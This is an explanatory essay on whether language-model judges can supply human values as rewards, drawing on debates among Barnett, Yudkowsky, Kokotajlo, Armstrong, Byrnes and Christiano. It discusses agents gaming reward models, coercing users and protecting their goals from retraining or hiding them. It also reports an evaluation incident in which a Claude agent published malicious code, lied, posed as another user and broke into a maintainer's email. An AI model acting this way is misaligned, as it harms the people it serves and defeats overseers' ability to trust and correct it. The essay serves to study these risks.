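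Barnett thought it would be unreasonable to require more than the reliability of an average person, and inconsistent with what MIRI had written. In Yudkowsky's essay, the missing information is in the brain of the wisher, an ordinary person, in the judgements they would make about each outcome.

But optimisation makes a judge's rare mistakes matter more. Suppose one plan in every 1,000 is terrible but gets top marks from the judge. An agent that compares 10 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of finding such a plan, while an agent that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. Barnett accepted a version of this point when the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo questioned him about the proposal.

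### What would the trained agent pursue?

Kokotajlo first asked whether Barnett meant that a developer could prompt GPT with "How good is this outcome?", build an agent to maximise the answer, and be finished. Barnett replied that specifying values well is basically what a good reward model requires. A developer who had that and had also solved "inner alignment" would be close to building a broadly human-level AI with human values. He listed several problems that would remain. Superintelligent systems would need oversight beyond human ability, partly because a human-level specification might have strange flaws when optimised to the extreme. Developers would also have to rule out catastrophic bugs, and somebody would have to deal with values drifting as cultures change. He expected millions of well-behaved human-level AIs to be a great help with oversight.

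Kokotajlo then wrote out the plan. The developer asks a language model whether outcomes are good and uses the answers to reward an agent. The agent might be a further-trained copy of the same model, so that the two share the same concepts. If inner alignment is solved and the bugs and the drift are fixed, the plan succeeds. Barnett agreed that this was basically his proposal, but he did not want to commit to the exact steps because real engineering would change them. He thought the general strategy had a more than 50 per cent chance of working to his own satisfaction.

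That estimate depends heavily on what "inner alignment" includes. Barnett meant a solution to malign generalisation, so that an agent keeps following the objectives it learned when it meets situations unlike its training. His comparison was a child who learns that murder is wrong and still doesn't want to kill anyone after gaining power as an adult. Kokotajlo asked which objective the agent was supposed to have learned, and offered three candidates. They would produce the same behaviour most of the time, but two unusual situations separate them:

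| What the agent pursues | Somebody alters the reward model to approve of everything | The agent reads about a harmful text that fools the unaltered reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the reward model scores highly | Takes advantage of the change | Writes the text |
| Whatever it would score highly if working normally | Ignores the change | Writes the text |
| What is actually good | Ignores the change | Does not write it |

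Barnett chose the second objective, adding that he might not fully understand the distinction. Kokotajlo answered with the case in the last column. An agent reading a research paper finds an example of plainly harmful or dishonest text that the reward model scores highly. Nobody has tampered with anything, so the reward model is working normally when it makes this mistake. An agent with the second objective would write the text as soon as it learned of the example, even after release, when training had stopped and there was no reward left to collect.

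We can't fix the second objective by saying that a judge which makes such a mistake isn't working normally. Somebody would still have to say which verdicts are mistakes, and that requires the knowledge of what is good that the judge was supposed to supply. Training won't settle the matter either, because if the reward model is fooled during training, the reward favours the first two objectives over the third, much as mistaken labels favour a human simulator over a direct translator.

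Kokotajlo also thought that Barnett's definition assumed away most of the difficulty. AI systems already generalise beyond their training, and they can do so in many ways. More capable agents have more options, such as behaving well in training for reasons of their own. Making sure that an agent learns the intended objective and keeps it in very unfamiliar situations sounded to him like the whole alignment problem. He allowed that the middle objective might be good enough for safety when combined with the rest of the plan, but he was sceptical and wanted to see the argument spelled out.

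### MIRI's reply

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting people. He said he himself had not expected this since 1996, at least for questions as simple as whether a person would give something a thumbs up. He said the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences rather than its predictions. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need bearings if anyone could build it, but better bearings are no reason to expect it to work.

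On this reading, the complexity of human values matters for a different reason than Barnett supposed. Developers have no reliable method for giving an AI any chosen preference, and a more detailed preference gives them more chances to get something wrong. Yudkowsky admitted that MIRI had not foreseen GPT-4 and so had not worded its older explanations to prevent this misunderstanding.

Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of thinking that AI would fail to understand people, and his post explicitly disclaims that accusation. His point was about having a function that a developer can use. He endorsed another reader's summary that a very short program can now point to roughly human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good.

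A language model can supply a reward that developers can compute, which training requires. A sceptic objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that program solves part of the problem. But a stranger on the phone lacks the context, takes minutes to reply and could never keep up with millions of decisions, whereas a model can read everything the agent has written and score it immediately. If the agent and the judge share a network, the judge may also have the agent's knowledge available. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, however, because easy access to verdicts doesn't determine what an agent trained on them will want.

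#### Does training correct bad preferences?

Defenders of MIRI's position argued that preferences are likely to be harder to get right than beliefs. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, and the faulty reasoning behind one false belief will probably cause errors in other subjects too, so training an AI to be accurate about almost anything improves its beliefs in general. This training doesn't correct its preferences in the same way, because an AI can be excellent at astronomy without caring about human welfare.

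A critic responded that this depends on what the developer rewards. If half of the training examples reward the AI for treating people well, then a bad preference lowers its reward as much as a false belief does. Corrections also get finer as training goes on. For example, an AI that has learned not to lie can later learn the exceptions.

The defenders answered that a reward acts on behaviour, and the wrong preference can produce the right behaviour. Suppose a developer wants an AI to make as much diamond as possible, but the AI ends up wanting to calculate the digits of pi. If it also believes that making diamonds now will help it calculate more digits later, it will make just as many diamonds as the AI the developer wanted, so any reward for diamonds will be the same for both.

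Another researcher put the issue in terms of simplicity. If training tends to find the simplest objective that fits the rewards, the outcome depends on how much longer the description of a good objective is than the descriptions of its rivals. Suppose an AI with a crude picture of the world needs 50 bits to specify human welfare and 40 bits to specify some rival goal. If each extra bit halves an objective's weight, the rival starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. A better picture of the world might reduce these figures to 20 and 10 bits, which would make human welfare far easier to specify but leave the rival's advantage unchanged. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones, but the example shows why a model's growing knowledge of human values need not make it more likely to adopt them.

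### Inferring goals from what people do

Barnett's proposal relies on asking what is good. Developers might prefer to infer what people want from their behaviour, which is harder to fake than a statement, but Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved that behaviour alone can't reveal the goals of someone who may be irrational. A player who wins a chess game may have wanted to win and played well, or wanted to lose and played badly. Choosing between these explanations requires what Armstrong calls normative assumptions, which further observation can't supply.

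In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2023) proposes getting these assumptions from a language model. He told GPT-3 that Garry Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move against the computer Deep Blue, with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. Armstrong then described the same move in a game against Kasparov's young daughter, whom he was trying to encourage. This time GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Because the move was the same, the difference between the answers came from what the model had learned about prize money and parents.

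These were a few selected examples, but the idea is sound, and current models would handle much subtler cases. A reader who repeated the test got the sensible answers from a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback, while the original base model produced a wide range of creative but unhelpful ones. So some of the assumptions, or at least the habit of stating them when asked, came from OpenAI's tuning choices rather than from human text in general.

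Armstrong's main caveat is that a language model only connects descriptions of behaviour to descriptions of goals. An AI told to "ensure human flourishing" still has to apply those words to the world as people would, including in situations nobody has described before. Readers disagreed about how serious this is. One expected capable models to learn the meanings well enough from text. Another pointed out that an agent with a goal stated in words can make its task easier by stretching what the words mean. If a separate model interprets the goal, the agent can't redefine the words, but it can still try to fool that model. Armstrong's method would give a better account of what people want, but an agent could still exploit it as it could any other judge.

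### Agents that learn from experience

GPT-4 got most of its abilities from imitating text, but in a 2025 preprint, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted that future agents would learn mostly by acting in the world. The agents' rewards would come from measurable signals such as exam results, costs or heart rate. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit each user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then gradually adjust the mixture based on how satisfied the user was.

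Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with the prediction but thinks this plan would produce agents with no concern for people. A capable agent could increase the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise endlessly. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward also depends on the user's satisfaction, the agent gains by pressuring the user to express it. Byrnes argues that letting a second learning process choose among a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

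A language-model judge would handle some of these examples better than a formula. Any current assistant that knew about the paint shaker would deny that the user had become fitter, showing the kind of common sense that impressed Barnett. But the judge has to know about the paint shaker, and an agent that depends on the judge's approval gets more reward if the judge doesn't. Byrnes expects that including any learned component in the reward will change how agents game it but won't stop them. The experiments on exploited judges support him so far, although those policies succeeded with wrong sums and invented rules, which are much less serious than coercion.

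Byrnes's other objection would apply even to a perfect reward. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe choose between plans with a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. The estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes points out that people refuse addictive drugs they would find highly rewarding, and some even take medicine that blocks the drugs' effects, to protect what they value now from their own reward system. An agent might likewise protect its current values from its reward, against its developer's interests. Training corrects a bad estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its reward.

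Developers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing profitable agents, until one is capable enough to anticipate it and hide its goals. One critic was more hopeful, suggesting that an agent might learn to avoid coercion before it became able to coerce anyone, because its clumsy early attempts would fail and earn negative feedback. Byrnes rejects this kind of inference because an agent that cooperates in the 95 per cent of situations where cooperation benefits it has been given no reason to cooperate in the other 5 per cent.

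Byrnes thinks today's language models are different. In pretraining, a model learns to predict which words people write next, and it then writes those words itself. A tuned assistant that acts kindly has therefore probably inherited the behaviour from people, and Byrnes counts this as evidence in the assistant's favour. An agent that learned everything from reward would not inherit behaviour from people this way. If he is right, GPT-4's good conduct is weak evidence about how agents will behave if they owe most of their abilities to reinforcement learning, even if GPT-4 is the judge that rewards them.

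### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people couldn't stop them.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, described training on human feedback as a temporary fix, because it rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Models are learning to game the grading. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent that published malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, posed as a second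 user who supported its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

To do this, the agent had to understand human judgement well enough to predict what would reassure a maintainer, and it used that prediction to deceive one. This is the gap between predicting and caring that Yudkowsky described. The incident is weaker evidence about rewards from language models, because Field doesn't report what training led to the behaviour, and a single incident can't show how common the behaviour is.

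In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Barnett's "over 50 per cent" was an estimate for something different, a general strategy that would reach human-level AI, with oversight of anything smarter still to be solved.

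### Where the disagreement lies

Some of this dispute is about facts that nobody can yet check. One is whether an agent rewarded for good verdicts learns to want good outcomes or high scores, since both look the same in ordinary tests. Another is how much of current models' decent behaviour will last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger rates most current models as pretty well aligned. He would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a median human, but he is still very worried about later systems. The relevance of current models' niceness was also one of the main points in dispute when Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2026 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

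People who accept the same facts can also disagree about what they show. If a robot cleaned a room as its owner intended, broke nothing, respected ordinary moral rules and let anyone switch it off, Barnett's side would say that researchers had solved a substantial part of what they used to call the alignment problem. MIRI's side would say it showed only that a fairly weak system behaves well, which was never the worry. Part of the disagreement is about what MIRI's older essays meant, but Barnett himself said that this mattered much less than whether MIRI's current arguments are right. Those arguments have not softened much. In an August 2026 debate with the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, transcribed in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky still said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the ability of current institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed.

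There is also no agreement on what the reward function should measure. If human values are whatever people would say about their values in each situation, then predicting those statements is a reasonable goal, and a good enough predictor achieves it. Children seem to learn values from examples and correction, which gives this view some support. But people also say what others expect of them, and few would let a system that maximised their stated approval control the future. If values are instead what people really want, which may differ from what they say, there is no record of the right answers for training or testing a predictor.
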